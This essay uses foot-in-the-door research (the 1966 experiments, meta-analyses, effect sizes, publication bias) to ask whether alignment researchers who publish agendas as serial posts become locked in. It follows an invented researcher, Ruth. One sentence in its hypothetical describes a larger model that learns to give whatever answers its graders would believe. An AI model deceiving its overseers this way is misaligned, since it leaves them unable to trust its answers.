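# Foot-in-the-door and escalating small commitments as a model for serialized argument

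## The technique, and the question about a researcher's posts

The foot-in-the-door technique means getting someone to agree to a large request by first asking for a small favour. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with favours between strangers, such as a signature followed by a donation. Something similar may happen to a person who publishes an argument in instalments and commits to a little more with each one. This possibility matters in AI alignment, where researchers often set out their plans in a series of blog posts.

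Ruth, an invented researcher, begins with a post about a small experiment. She trained a language model to answer easy questions honestly, and it also became somewhat more honest on questions a little harder than the ones in training. She claims no more than that. In the second post she suggests an explanation for this carry-over, and in the third she argues that it should grow as models get larger. Over the next four posts, she proposes a way to measure it, answers critics, extends the argument to questions that no human can check, and compares her approach with its rivals. By the eighth, she has two collaborators, a grant application and a named programme to defend, which is to train AI systems to be honest where people can check the answers and rely on the carry-over where they can't.

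Then another group tests a much larger model and finds no carry-over. That model has learned to give whatever answers its graders would believe. The third post now looks wrong, and the last three depend on it. If the result had come out a week after her first post, Ruth would probably have shrugged and tried something else. She may take it less seriously now, for any of several reasons, some of them good.

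Experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique compare two groups of people. One group gets a small request, such as signing a petition, and later a bigger one, such as giving up an afternoon for the same cause. The control group gets only the bigger request, called the target request. If a larger share of the first group agrees to it, the small request made a difference. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments of this kind in 1966. Isenberg and Brauer, in their reference article *Commitment and Consistency*, call the small favour a preparatory act and note that almost anything relevant will work, such as filling in a survey, reading an article or putting a sticker on a car.

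The experiments need a control group because some people would agree to the large request without a small one first. Ruth has no control group, since nobody can observe what would have happened if she had stopped after one post. Most of the difficulty in applying the technique to her comes from that.

### What an alignment agenda is, and why it comes in posts

*AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, defines alignment research as work to make AI systems behave in line with what people intend and value. The field's founding premise is that aligning AI systems with human values can avert catastrophes in which they escape human control. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, describes the research as putting this contested belief into practice. Part of the work also concerns systems more capable than any now running, so an author may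 have to work from an unproven premise for a long time before anyone can test it.

A research agenda is a researcher's stated problem, the premises behind it and the planned line of work. In Ruth's case the problem is how to get honest answers to questions nobody can check, the main premise is that honesty carries over, and the plan is a set of experiments on larger and larger models. Real agendas have the same parts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, summarizes dozens in a line or two each. One is "debate", a proposal to get trustworthy work out of untrusted AI systems by having them argue against each other. It rests on the premise that true claims are, in the limit, easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. A researcher who rejected that premise would have to give up most of the agenda too.

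The catalogue's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also gives a "theory of change" for an agenda, an account of how the work is supposed to make AI safer. In the entry on pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools for looking inside a model to concrete safety problems, the theory is that this work will quickly yield ways to detect things like hidden goals. The entry also lists names. Agendas in this field often belong to particular people, unlike a standard laboratory method.

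Much of this writing appears outside journals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about clear reasoning. He published his essays there in "sequences", sets of posts meant to be read in a fixed order. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a hub for technical alignment research, in 2018 with three new sequences. Here, a series means a set of posts that one author publishes in order, with later posts relying on earlier ones.

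Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, planned *Iterated Amplification* as a series with exactly this structure. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI by repeatedly combining human judgement with help from the AI systems trained so far. The first part of the series clarifies the problem, the second explains the intuitions behind the approach, and the third describes the scheme. New posts were due every two or three days.

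A good share of the field's output appears on the forums. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv. Forum posts usually had a single author or a team of fewer than five, partly because the forum was slow to let posts list several authors. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of the most theoretical cluster of work. These counts cover posts of every kind, so they indicate where theoretical agendas tend to appear but not how many come as series. Reviews of the academic literature can miss this material altogether. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covered only peer-reviewed research and acknowledged that this left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which are central places for discussion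 in parts of the field.

Kirchner and colleagues attribute the spread of alignment research across so many informal channels to speed. OpenAI has made a similar choice. *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". OpenAI wants to post promising ideas early so that other people can criticise them.

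The other reason is that there are few alternatives. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that some foundational work deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post receives but does not suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a benchmark score. They are starting a journal for such work. However, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026), the editors will decline agenda and position essays without review if these lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so an early, loosely argued agenda will still need another forum.

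Ruth may not get careful expert review by posting on a forum. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) describes the feedback on informally published work as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. A serious objection to a third post may arrive only after the eighth has attracted many readers. If publishing makes authors harder to correct, posting early to get corrections partly defeats its own purpose.

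### Commitment, consistency pressure and lock-in

A commitment is an act or statement that ties a person to a later course of action or opinion. Isenberg and Brauer's examples include stating an intention, agreeing to a first request and signing a public pledge. Publishing a claim under one's own name seems to be another. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argues that commitments bind people most when they are active, public, effortful and freely chosen.

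Psychologists have more than one explanation for why commitments bind people. According to Isenberg and Brauer, the most popular explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique is self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A woman who has signed a petition about road safety may conclude that she cares about road safety, and then consider the next request with that belief in mind. Ruth might do the same with her archive. If someone asked how sure she is of the carry-over, she could consult the evidence, or she could infer her confidence from having spent eight posts defending it.

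People also like to appear consistent to others, and a public reversal can make an author seem careless or unreliable. Consistency pressure is the pull to act or speak in line with what one did or said before, whatever the source of the pull. The source matters because it affects when a person feels the pull. Ruth would feel it even over drafts that nobody had read if she is protecting her picture of herself. If she is protecting her image with readers, she would feel it mainly in front of them, and she might change her mind in private long before she said so.

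All this might produce lock-in. An author is locked in when she responds less to contrary evidence than she would have without the earlier posts. This definition doesn't depend on how long she keeps going.

Persistence alone is therefore not lock-in. Ruth could be right to work on her agenda for ten years if the evidence kept supporting it or the objections were weak. Research would go badly if people dropped every line of work at the first poor result. Conversely, an author who publicly abandons an agenda may still have been locked in, if she would have abandoned it two years sooner had she not written the earlier posts.

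### Four reasons to stay with an agenda

Of the four reasons, only consistency pressure makes the foot-in-the-door technique a good model. If it is affecting Ruth, we would expect her to discount the new result simply because she has said otherwise before, even when she would lose nothing by changing her mind.

She may also have good reason to be confident. Between the first post and the eighth she ran more experiments, read the literature and answered critics, and some of what she learned may support the agenda. She may even know of a flaw in the other group's test that an outsider would miss. In that case a muted response is correct. A colleague who had learned the same things without writing any posts would react the same way, so comparing her with such a colleague is a rough way to tell justified confidence from the other explanations for her reaction.

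Withdrawing an earlier premise also means repairing the later posts that rely on it. Ruth's third post supports three others. To withdraw it properly, she would have to go through each of them, decide what survives and say so, and she might reasonably prefer to spend the month on new experiments. The amount of work depends more on the structure of the argument than on her psychology. A premise that nothing else relies on takes little work to drop, however often she has repeated it, while one that she mentioned once and then built on takes a lot. The need for this work should also do more to delay what she publishes than to change what she believes.

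Outside rewards are the last reason. Funders, employers and readers may come to know a researcher by her agenda, and dropping it can mean losing a grant, a post or a following. Forum writing earns little formal credit. *An alignment journal features and policies* points out that academic institutions regard review on forums as informal, and one aim of the planned journal is to make the best results legible to funders. Where formal credentials are scarce, a researcher may have to rely partly on a recognisable agenda for her standing, which would give her more to lose by dropping it. That last point is an inference, and the incentive could instead favour changing her mind, since an audience that admires people for admitting mistakes would reward Ruth for a prompt retraction.

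Consistency pressure, the effort of rewriting and outside rewards can each produce lock-in, but justified confidence cannot if the two versions of Ruth being compared know the same things. The reasons will usually occur together, and an author may be unable to tell which is influencing her. However, they call for different remedies. A funder who promised to keep paying researchers after a change of direction would weaken one outside reward without reducing the effort of rewriting.

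### Putting the question so that evidence could answer it

The testable question is whether each additional post makes the author respond less to the same contrary evidence.

A response is easy to mismeasure. Suppose that Ruth gives her premise a probability of 60% after the first post and 90% after the eighth. The contrary result then arrives, and suppose it is four times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to divide her odds by four:

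- From 60%, her odds go from 3:2 to 3:8, and her probability falls to about 27%.
- From 90%, her odds go from 9:1 to 9:4, and her probability falls to about 69%.

She drops 33 percentage points in one case and 21 in the other, but she gives the evidence the same weight in both. An observer who compared percentage points would mistake the smaller drop for stubbornness. If she had gone from 90% to only 82%, she would have halved her odds when she should have quartered them, and that shortfall would be a sign of lock-in. The calculation takes her starting 90% as given. If eight posts of advocacy raised her to 90% without any new evidence, something has already gone wrong, and testing her response to the next result will not detect it.

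Few researchers publish odds, so an observer must look for other signs: a correction added to an old post, a change in the plan of work, or the time between an objection and a reply that concedes something. One sign can appear without the others. For example, Ruth might quietly move to other experiments and leave all eight posts uncorrected.

Comparing her responses to "the same contrary evidence" requires objections of equal strength to the first post and the eighth, and her knowledge must be held fixed. In an ideal experiment, many researchers would write the same series of drafts and be randomly assigned to publish them or keep them private, with the private group as the control. All of them would then see an identical contrary result, some after one draft, some after four and some after eight. Even this design would isolate only the effect of publishing, since a person can feel bound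 by a private draft. To measure the effect of writing, the experimenter would need another group who studied the same material and wrote nothing.

Ruth's responsiveness might fall a little with every post, as the foot-in-the-door comparison suggests, or it might fall once, when she first takes a public position, and then stay level. The phrase "each further post" describes only the first pattern. The second would still be lock-in, but the serial format would have little to do with it, and a single long paper would commit her just as strongly.

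Real authors decide for themselves whether to write a series and when to stop. A researcher who loses faith in her premise at the third post may never write a fourth. The people who reach an eighth are therefore disproportionately those who met no convincing objection or were hard to convince to begin with. Comparing them with people who wrote a single post would make it look as if writing a series commits people to their views, even if it had no effect on what anyone believed.

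## The 1966 experiments and the size of the effect since

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, avoided this kind of self-selection by randomly assigning who received a small request first. They ran two experiments in Palo Alto, California. The second is more famous, but the first is easier to interpret.

### The survey team and the lawn sign

In the first experiment, a man phoned women picked at random from the telephone directory and said he represented the "California Consumers' Group". Three days later, a caller asked the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. The experiment had four groups of 36 women, including a control group that heard only this second request.

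| What happened in the earlier call | Agreed to admit the survey team |
| --- | --- |
| The woman answered questions about the soaps she used | 52.8% (19 of 36) |
| She agreed to answer, but the caller asked nothing further | 33.3% (12 of 36) |
| The caller described his organisation and requested nothing | 27.8% (10 of 36) |
| No earlier call | 22.2% (8 of 36) |

The call with no request tested whether familiarity alone could explain why the women agreed. This was plausible because, as Dolinski (2016) points out in *Techniques of Social Influence*, people are readier to help an organisation they have heard of, and trust matters a good deal when the favour is to let strangers into the house. But only two more women agreed after this call than with no call at all.

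With groups this small, a difference of two or even four women could easily be luck. The gap of 31 percentage points between the women who answered the soap questions and the control group is less likely to be luck, but its size is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about 9 to 52 points. The interval for the gap between answering the questions and merely agreeing to answer them includes zero, so this experiment can't establish that doing a small favour has more effect than agreeing to do one.

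The percentages also include women who refused the first request. Only about two thirds of those who heard it agreed to answer the soap questions, and none of the refusers later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser were right to count the refusers, because the control group also contains women who would have refused the soap questions, and dropping such women from only one group would inflate the effect. If exactly 24 of the 36 women in the first group answered the questions, for example, then all 19 acceptances came from those 24, and leaving out the refusers would raise the group's rate to 79%, against 22% in the control group.

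A fairer estimate of the effect on the willing women comes from assuming that the unwilling third would have refused the visit even without an earlier call. The eight acceptances in the control group would then also have come from about 24 willing women, so the first request raised acceptance among willing women from 33% to 79%. But refusing the first request may have made some women more likely to refuse the visit, in which case the effect on the willing women would be larger.

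In the second experiment, researchers went to people's homes and asked some residents to display a three-inch sign, either about safe driving or reading "Keep California Beautiful". They asked others to sign a petition on one of the same two subjects. Two weeks later a different person, who did not know which group a household was in, asked everyone to accept a very large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard. It would have hidden much of the house for a week or more.

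| Small request, two weeks earlier | People in the group | Agreed to the large sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition to keep California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The experiment's famous 76% figure comes from the group whose small request matched the large one in both issue and task. The result for the petition to keep California beautiful is arguably more surprising. That request differed from the later one in issue, task and requester, yet nearly half of the people who had heard it agreed to the sign. A sense of obligation to the first requester can't explain that. Freedman and Fraser proposed what psychologists now call self-perception, in which doing a small favour leaves someone feeling like "the kind of person who does this sort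 of thing". Dolinski adds that even these two requests had something in common, because both served the public good.

Matching only the issue or only the task did no better than matching neither. If similarity worked by degrees, a partial match should have helped somewhat, but groups of around 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also assigned conditions by block rather than by household. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 112 residents on shared blocks provide less information than 112 unrelated people would.

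In Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology teacher who closely reread the 1966 paper could not find the figure behind the frequent textbook report that nearly everyone agreed to the small sign or the petition. The paper reports only that the four groups did not differ much in how many agreed. Without the agreement rate, readers can't repeat the calculation for willing participants in the lawn sign experiment, or tell how much of the effect came from agreeing to something and how much from hearing a request at all. In retelling the first experiment, Dolinski writes that the vast majority of the women answered the soap questions, but Freedman and Fraser reported about two thirds.

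Both experiments used non-profit organisations and causes that hardly anybody opposes. Freedman and Fraser did not assume that the result would carry over to campaigns for a product, a political candidate or a dogma. Later work on selling gives their caution some support. Peter Reingen raised more money for a heart-disease charity by first asking students a few survey questions, as Dolinski recounts. Reingen and Kernan (1979) expected the technique to work with a commercial request for information, but compliance did not differ significantly from the control group's. One null result doesn't prove that the technique fails in commerce, but it makes the extension to Ruth's case less secure, because informed people dispute her premise about honesty in a way that they don't dispute road safety.

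### Repeating the first experiment in Poland and Ukraine

Researchers ran dozens of variations after 1966, but few tried to repeat the original procedure exactly. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2019) describes one such attempt, which repeated the survey-team experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request made a difference in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 the effect was not significant in either country. Fewer people complied in 2013 than in 2003.

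One success in four attempts is a poor record for a classic finding, but the drop in compliance makes the failures hard to interpret. If only 2% of people will let a stranger's survey team into the house, a first request that increases acceptance by half brings it to 3%, and no experiment of ordinary size could detect the change. Macmillan Learning's teacher makes a similar point by asking what woman today would let in five or six unknown men after a phone call. A request repeated word for word no longer means what it did. A milder favour that people still sometimes grant would test the idea better, though it would copy the experiment less closely.

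Old studies of this kind can still replicate. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for a favour so large that people refuse it, then asks for the smaller one he wanted all along. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the 1975 experiment that introduced the technique and found the effect again.

### How to measure the effect

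Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also say that nobody has matched the effect size of the original studies. We need a common scale to see how far later results fell short, and the literature uses several.

The psychologist Jerry Burger reviewed the research in 1999 and pooled the counts from many experiments. Of 4,264 people who had received a small request first, 1,769 agreed to the target request, or 41.5%. In the control groups 1,156 of 4,092 agreed, or 28.3%. The difference is 13.2 percentage points. The same four counts yield all of the usual measures:

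- **The ratio of rates** divides one percentage by the other. Here 41.5 divided by 28.3 is 1.47, so people were 47% more likely to agree after a small request.
- **The odds ratio** uses odds, the number of people who agreed for each one who refused. The odds were 1,769 to 2,495 (0.71) after a small request and 1,156 to 2,936 (0.39) without one. Dividing 0.71 by 0.39 gives about 1.80.
- **The correlation, r,** measures how closely agreement goes with group membership. It is 0 if both groups agree at the same rate and 1 if everyone in one group agrees and nobody in the other does. For these counts r is 0.14.
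- **Hedges' g** is the difference between two group averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups and corrected slightly for small samples. A yes-or-no answer has no natural spread, so analysts often convert the odds ratio, multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55. An odds ratio of 1.80 becomes a g of about 0.32.

Burger calls the figure 1.47 an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of rates. Someone who converted it to g as an odds ratio would get 0.21 instead of 0.32, and would conclude that the technique is about a third weaker than Burger's data indicate.

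The two ratios diverge most when agreement is common. In the lawn-sign experiment the matching request multiplied the rate of agreement by 4.6 but the odds by almost 16. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who hears "sixteen times" will probably picture sixteen times as many people. Here are the 1966 results beside Burger's pool:

| Comparison | Rates of agreement | Difference in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio | r |
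| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey team, after soap questions | 52.8% against 22.2% | 31 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.32 |
| Lawn sign, after the matching request | 76.0% against 16.7% | 59 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 0.59 |
| Lawn sign, other three groups together | 47.6% against 16.7% | 31 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Burger's pooled experiments | 41.5% against 28.3% | 13 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.14 |

On every measure, the pooled effect is less than half as far from "no effect" as the most modest of the 1966 results.

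### The meta-analyses

By 1983, researchers had tried the foot-in-the-door technique for a range of good causes. Dolinski describes a campaign in which everyone asked in a small town agreed to wear a sticker about cancer, and they gave more generously than others when collectors came round the next day. That year, Arthur Beaman and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate and usually gives more weight to the larger ones. They covered more studies than an earlier review by William DeJong. They found that the small request tended to increase compliance, but they were less sure than DeJong that self-perception was the reason.

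A year later, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) estimated the effect at r = 0.17 in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*. They called this small and said that it held only under the best conditions, which included a prosocial topic, one where saying yes helps other people or a public cause. They estimated the effect of the rival door-in-the-face technique at r = 0.15.

If about half of all the people in an experiment agree, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to 58.5% agreement in one group and 41.5% in the other. A gap of 17 points would be valuable to a fundraiser. But the first request accounts for only 3% of the variation in people's answers (0.17 squared), so other things account for nearly all of the difference between one person and the next.

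A 1986 analysis by Edward Fern, Kent Monroe and Ramon Avila again favoured the technique, which worked whether one person made both requests or two different people did. Burger's 1999 review is best known for sorting the experiments by their conditions, but its pooled counts also gave an r of 0.14, reasonably close to the earlier best-case estimate of 0.17. In 2005 Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen also found a reliable effect in a meta-analysis comparing the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques.

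The five reviews do not confirm the effect independently, because each later one could draw on many of the same experiments as its predecessors, including the two from 1966. Any flaw in the early literature can therefore pass from one review to the next.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent analysis, collected experiments of any kind in which people did, recalled or imagined something morally good or bad and then had a chance to act again. For good first acts, it included 217 effect sizes from 31,242 participants. Effects were coded as positive when people switched direction and negative when they carried on as they had begun. For foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, g was −0.44, with a confidence interval from −0.59 to −0.29. The minus sign means that people acted consistently, though a reader who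 skims the abstract could easily think it means the technique failed.

To compare this with Burger, suppose that 28.3% of a control group agree. A g of 0.44 in the direction of consistency then implies that about 47% agree after a small request, with an interval from 40% to 53%. Burger's 41.5% is near the bottom of that range. Part of the difference may be because Ferguson and colleagues kept only prosocial requests, which is where Dillard and colleagues had found the effect. The two analyses also include different studies and weight them differently.

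The most recent large synthesis of work on sequential requests deals with the door-in-the-face technique. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports an r of 0.14 for agreeing to a request, across 89 comparisons, and only 0.08 for carrying it out, across 53. A similar gap may exist for the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser counted the people who said they would take the sign or admit the survey team, and such promises take less effort than the favours themselves.

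### When a good deed has the opposite effect

Moral licensing is the reverse pattern, in which someone does a good thing and then behaves worse, as if the good deed had given them permission. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the experiments that made the idea popular in 2001. Participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely than others to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring task.

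A woman who signs a petition might feel either committed to the cause or finished with it. Ferguson and colleagues found both patterns, in different kinds of experiment. When the second behaviour was bad, such as cheating, a good first act increased it (g = 0.25). A good first act reliably led to consistent behaviour only when the experimenter followed one prosocial request with a larger one.

The last finding limits how far the foot-in-the-door results apply, but it concerns moral behaviour alone. Ferguson and colleagues excluded foot-in-the-door studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research, because these fell outside their subject. Their "only" therefore doesn't show that the technique fails elsewhere. They also concluded that current theories can't readily explain the pattern. Self-perception, for instance, should make a person who has just done good less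 likely to cheat, whatever an experimenter requests.

Licensing has also had trouble replicating. A large multi-laboratory replication of Monin and Miller's work found an effect of 0.15 on a scale much like Hedges' g, compared with 0.87 in the original. According to Ferguson and colleagues, people who did the same exercise, writing about their own moral traits, gave less to charity in one study, behaved more generously in another and did not change in a third. Two earlier meta-analyses put the average licensing effect at slightly above 0.3, but they included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the same data with better checks for missing studies, the effect was much smaller and may have been zero.

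Campaigners worry about a related problem, "slacktivism", in which a token gesture takes the place of real help. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) tested this by offering people a badge promoting blood donation and then asking them to spend time at a promotional event. Accepting the badge increased volunteering among people first led to think about helping others. Among those led to think about the impression they made, it had no significant effect, but so few of them volunteered that a decrease would have been hard to detect.

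A researcher who publicly concedes a point could also go either way. Ruth might come to think of herself as someone who changes her mind, and concede the next point more easily. Or she might feel that she had proved her open-mindedness, and feel free to brush an objection aside. Experiments on petitions or badges can't show which is more likely.

### Studies that nobody published

Journals have tended to publish positive results more readily, and researchers often don't write up experiments that showed no effect. This publication bias makes the average published effect larger than the true effect.

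Small experiments make the bias worse. Suppose the true rates are Burger's, 28.3% without a small request and 41.5% with one, and a researcher tests this with 36 people per group, as Freedman and Fraser did in their first experiment. The groups would have to differ by about 22 points to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, and only about one such experiment in five would find a difference that large. If journals printed only those, every published study would report an effect of at least 22 points, although the true effect is 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the researcher would need about 200 people in each group.

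Pooling does not correct this, because the pooled results are still selected. Burger's total of more than 8,000 people almost rules out chance as the explanation for the difference. But if an equal number of people had taken part in unpublished experiments in which the small request had no effect, the true difference across all the experiments would be between six and seven points.

The evidence for a related technique, "but you are free", looked weaker when it was re-examined. Requesters who use the technique remind people that they can refuse, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that this increased compliance. In *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) judged only seven studies to be at low risk of bias. Those seven showed no clear effect (g = 0.11, interval −0.18 to 0.40). Most of the recent studies were too small to detect the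 effect the earlier meta-analysis reported. Pascual, who co-wrote the 2005 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door technique, also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

The foot-in-the-door effect may not collapse in the same way, because it has a larger literature and several decades of field experiments behind it, many of which measured real donations or hours of help. But the earliest results were the most dramatic, many experiments were small, and the most faithful replication mostly failed. Most likely, a small prosocial request does make a larger one somewhat more acceptable on average, but by less than the published 13 points.

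### From the average to one person

Taken at face value, the 13-point difference corresponds to about 28 of 100 people like those in Burger's pool agreeing to the large request on its own, and about 41 agreeing after a small one. If the small request never puts anyone off, 28 people would agree in either case, 59 would refuse in either case, and 13 would agree only after the small request. A charity would have to make the small request to seven or eight people to gain one extra yes.

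On these figures, 28 of the 41 people who granted the large favour after the small one would have done so anyway. The small request made the difference for the other 13, or about one in three.

Even that fraction holds only if the small request puts nobody off. If it won over 20 people and irritated 7 who would otherwise have agreed, the totals would be the same, but the small request would be responsible for nearly half of the acceptances. The totals also don't show whether most people feel a slight pull or a few feel a strong one. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases because they see each person's answer either with the small request or without it, never both.

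So even if writing posts affected authors in the same way and as strongly as agreeing to small favours affects strangers, Ruth's loyalty to her agenda would be weak evidence that her early posts had trapped her.

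## What makes the second yes more or less likely

An average gain of 13 points conceals some experiments in which the small request worked very well and others in which it backfired. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, explained the spread by arguing that a small request can set off six psychological processes, which don't all push in the same direction:

- Self-perception raises agreement, because a favour leaves people thinking of themselves as helpful.
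- Reciprocity and reactance lower it. People expect to take turns at doing favours, so someone who has just granted one may feel that the requester has no business asking again. Reactance is the urge to resist when somebody seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose.
- Conformity can do either, because people are readier to grant a request if they think most others would.
- Consistency needs raise agreement among people who like to act as they have acted before, and can lower it among people who don't.
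- Attribution is a person's explanation of why she agreed the first time. "I wanted to help" makes later agreement more likely, and "they paid me" makes it less likely.
- Commitment raises agreement when the second request extends something she has already taken on.

These overlap, and attribution is especially hard to separate from self-perception because both concern what people conclude from their own behaviour. A theory in which some forces increase agreement and others reduce it can also be made to fit almost any result afterwards, so it is useful only if it predicts which conditions will bring more agreement. To find those conditions, Burger grouped the published experiments by procedure and pooled the results for each group.

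### The first favour, and the reason for doing it

People are more likely to agree to the second request when the first one involves them more. In Burger's pooled results, 27.9% of people in the control groups agreed to the target request, compared with 35.8% of those whose first task involved them only slightly and 44.0% of those whose first task involved them more. Self-perception would produce this pattern, because people learn little about themselves from a trivial act. However, if the first request is so large that nearly everyone refuses it, later agreement falls, perhaps because people also draw conclusions about themselves from refusing.

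Burger also found more agreement among people who carried out the first favour than among people who only promised to. Individual experiments are less clear. Freedman and Fraser's survey experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. *Self‐Inference and the Foot‐in‐the‐Door Technique* (1990) reports a field experiment that varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out, and neither affected their attitudes or their answer to the second request. In an experiment Dolinski published in 2000, people who tried to do the first favour and failed were still more likely to grant the second. So people don't seem to need to succeed at the first favour, and it is uncertain whether doing it works better than promising to.

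Praise strengthens the effect. When researchers tested this, 24.4% of controls agreed to the target request, compared with 45.7% of people who had first received a small request and 57.6% of those who had also been told how helpful they were. Payment weakens it. Among people who did the first favour for nothing, 50.0% agreed to the second, compared with 38.3% of those who had been paid.

Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tested praise and payment together. Someone posing as a fellow participant asked students to sign a petition about homelessness. Some signed for nothing, some received a dollar, and some were told afterwards that they were helpful people. All then rated their own character. Two days later, a caller asked them to help with a food drive. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance*, 32%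 of the control group volunteered, compared with 51% of the students who had signed unpaid. The students who had received a dollar were no more willing than the control group. They also saw themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid signers did, while the praised students saw themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more.

Praise could also work by putting people in a good mood or making them like the person who praised them. Neither explanation fits this experiment well, because a mood would probably fade in two days and a different person made the second request.

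Telling people how others responded is a good test because self-perception and conformity predict opposite effects. Suppose a woman signs a petition and then hears that hardly anyone else has. If she is working out what kind of person she is, this should strengthen her conclusion, since she did what most people wouldn't. If she is following the crowd, it should make her less willing to do more. Burger found that people who hear that few others agree are less likely to grant the second request, so conformity seems to outweigh self-perception here. A cool reception for Ruth's early posts might therefore discourage her from writing the rest, even if she still thought of herself as their defender.

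### More of the same task

The largest of Burger's main pooled effects comes from target requests that he counted as continuing the first task, such as answering further questions after a short set. Agreement was 53.3% after a first request and 27.9% in the control groups (r = 0.25). The 25-point gap is almost twice the overall difference of 13 points. This condition is also the closest to what Ruth does, because each of her posts adds to a job she has already started.

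The control figure depends heavily on a 1980 study by Allen and colleagues, which included 836 of the 1,974 people in the control groups (42%). Without that study, the share of people who agreed without a first request rises four points to about 32%, while the share who agreed after one hardly changes, at about 52%. This implies that only about 22% of the controls in the 1980 study agreed, well below the rate in the other studies.

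This is a weakness of adding up people across experiments. Suppose that two studies both find no effect at all:

| | Small request first | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study A, an unpopular favour | 20 of 100 agree (20%) | 160 of 800 agree (20%) |
| Study B, a popular favour | 400 of 800 agree (50%) | 50 of 100 agree (50%) |
| Both added together | 420 of 900 agree (47%) | 210 of 900 agree (23%) |

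The total shows a gap of more than 23 points, all of it because Study A has most of the controls and Study B has most of the other participants. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the effect within each study and then averaging the effects. Burger's data are much less imbalanced than this example, and removing the 1980 study still leaves a gap of 20 points. With groups of roughly equal size, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20, which is still higher than the 0.14 for the technique as a whole. The continued task probably works better than most forms of the technique, though by less than the published figure suggests.

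People who have answered the first few questions of a survey may agree to continue for several reasons. One could be commitment, since someone who has begun a job may feel bound to finish it. Isenberg and Brauer add that an act commits people more strongly the harder it is to undo, and answers already given to an interviewer are hard to take back. But the person has also learned that the survey is harmless, that the interviewer is polite and that each question takes ten seconds, while someone in the control group has to guess. She has also already stopped what she was doing, so continuing disrupts her less than starting would.

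A better comparison would use a control group who watched someone else answer the first few questions. They would know as much about the task without having done any of it. If they agreed to the long survey as readily as the people who had answered questions themselves, familiarity would be enough to explain the effect without commitment.

The same ambiguity applies to Ruth, who by her fourth post can write the next instalment faster than she could start on a new subject. Because persistence differs from lock-in, the result for continued tasks gives some reason to expect a fifth post from her, but much less reason to expect her to discount a bad experimental result.

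### A different request, straight away

People can be less likely to agree to a request if it comes immediately after a smaller one than if it comes alone. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a larger request of people who had agreed to a small one, either immediately or two days later. The second request came from either the same person or someone new, and was for a different task on behalf of the same organisation.

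When the same person made the second request immediately after the first, only 7% agreed, compared with 27% of the control group. After a delay of two days, 62.5% agreed. The technique also worked without a delay when a new person made the second request. Reciprocity and reactance can explain this pattern. Someone who has just done a favour may think it is now the other person's turn, and an immediate second request looks like taking advantage. These feelings fade in two days, and they don't apply to a new person who has received nothing yet.

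Chartrand and colleagues made the second request to people who had agreed to the first. That may have inflated the 62.5%, but it can't explain the 7%.

People readily agree to continue a task, even though that request also tends to come straight away and from the same person. They seem to resist when the requester asks for a new favour before doing anything in return. Further questions in a survey may just feel like the rest of the favour they have already agreed to do.

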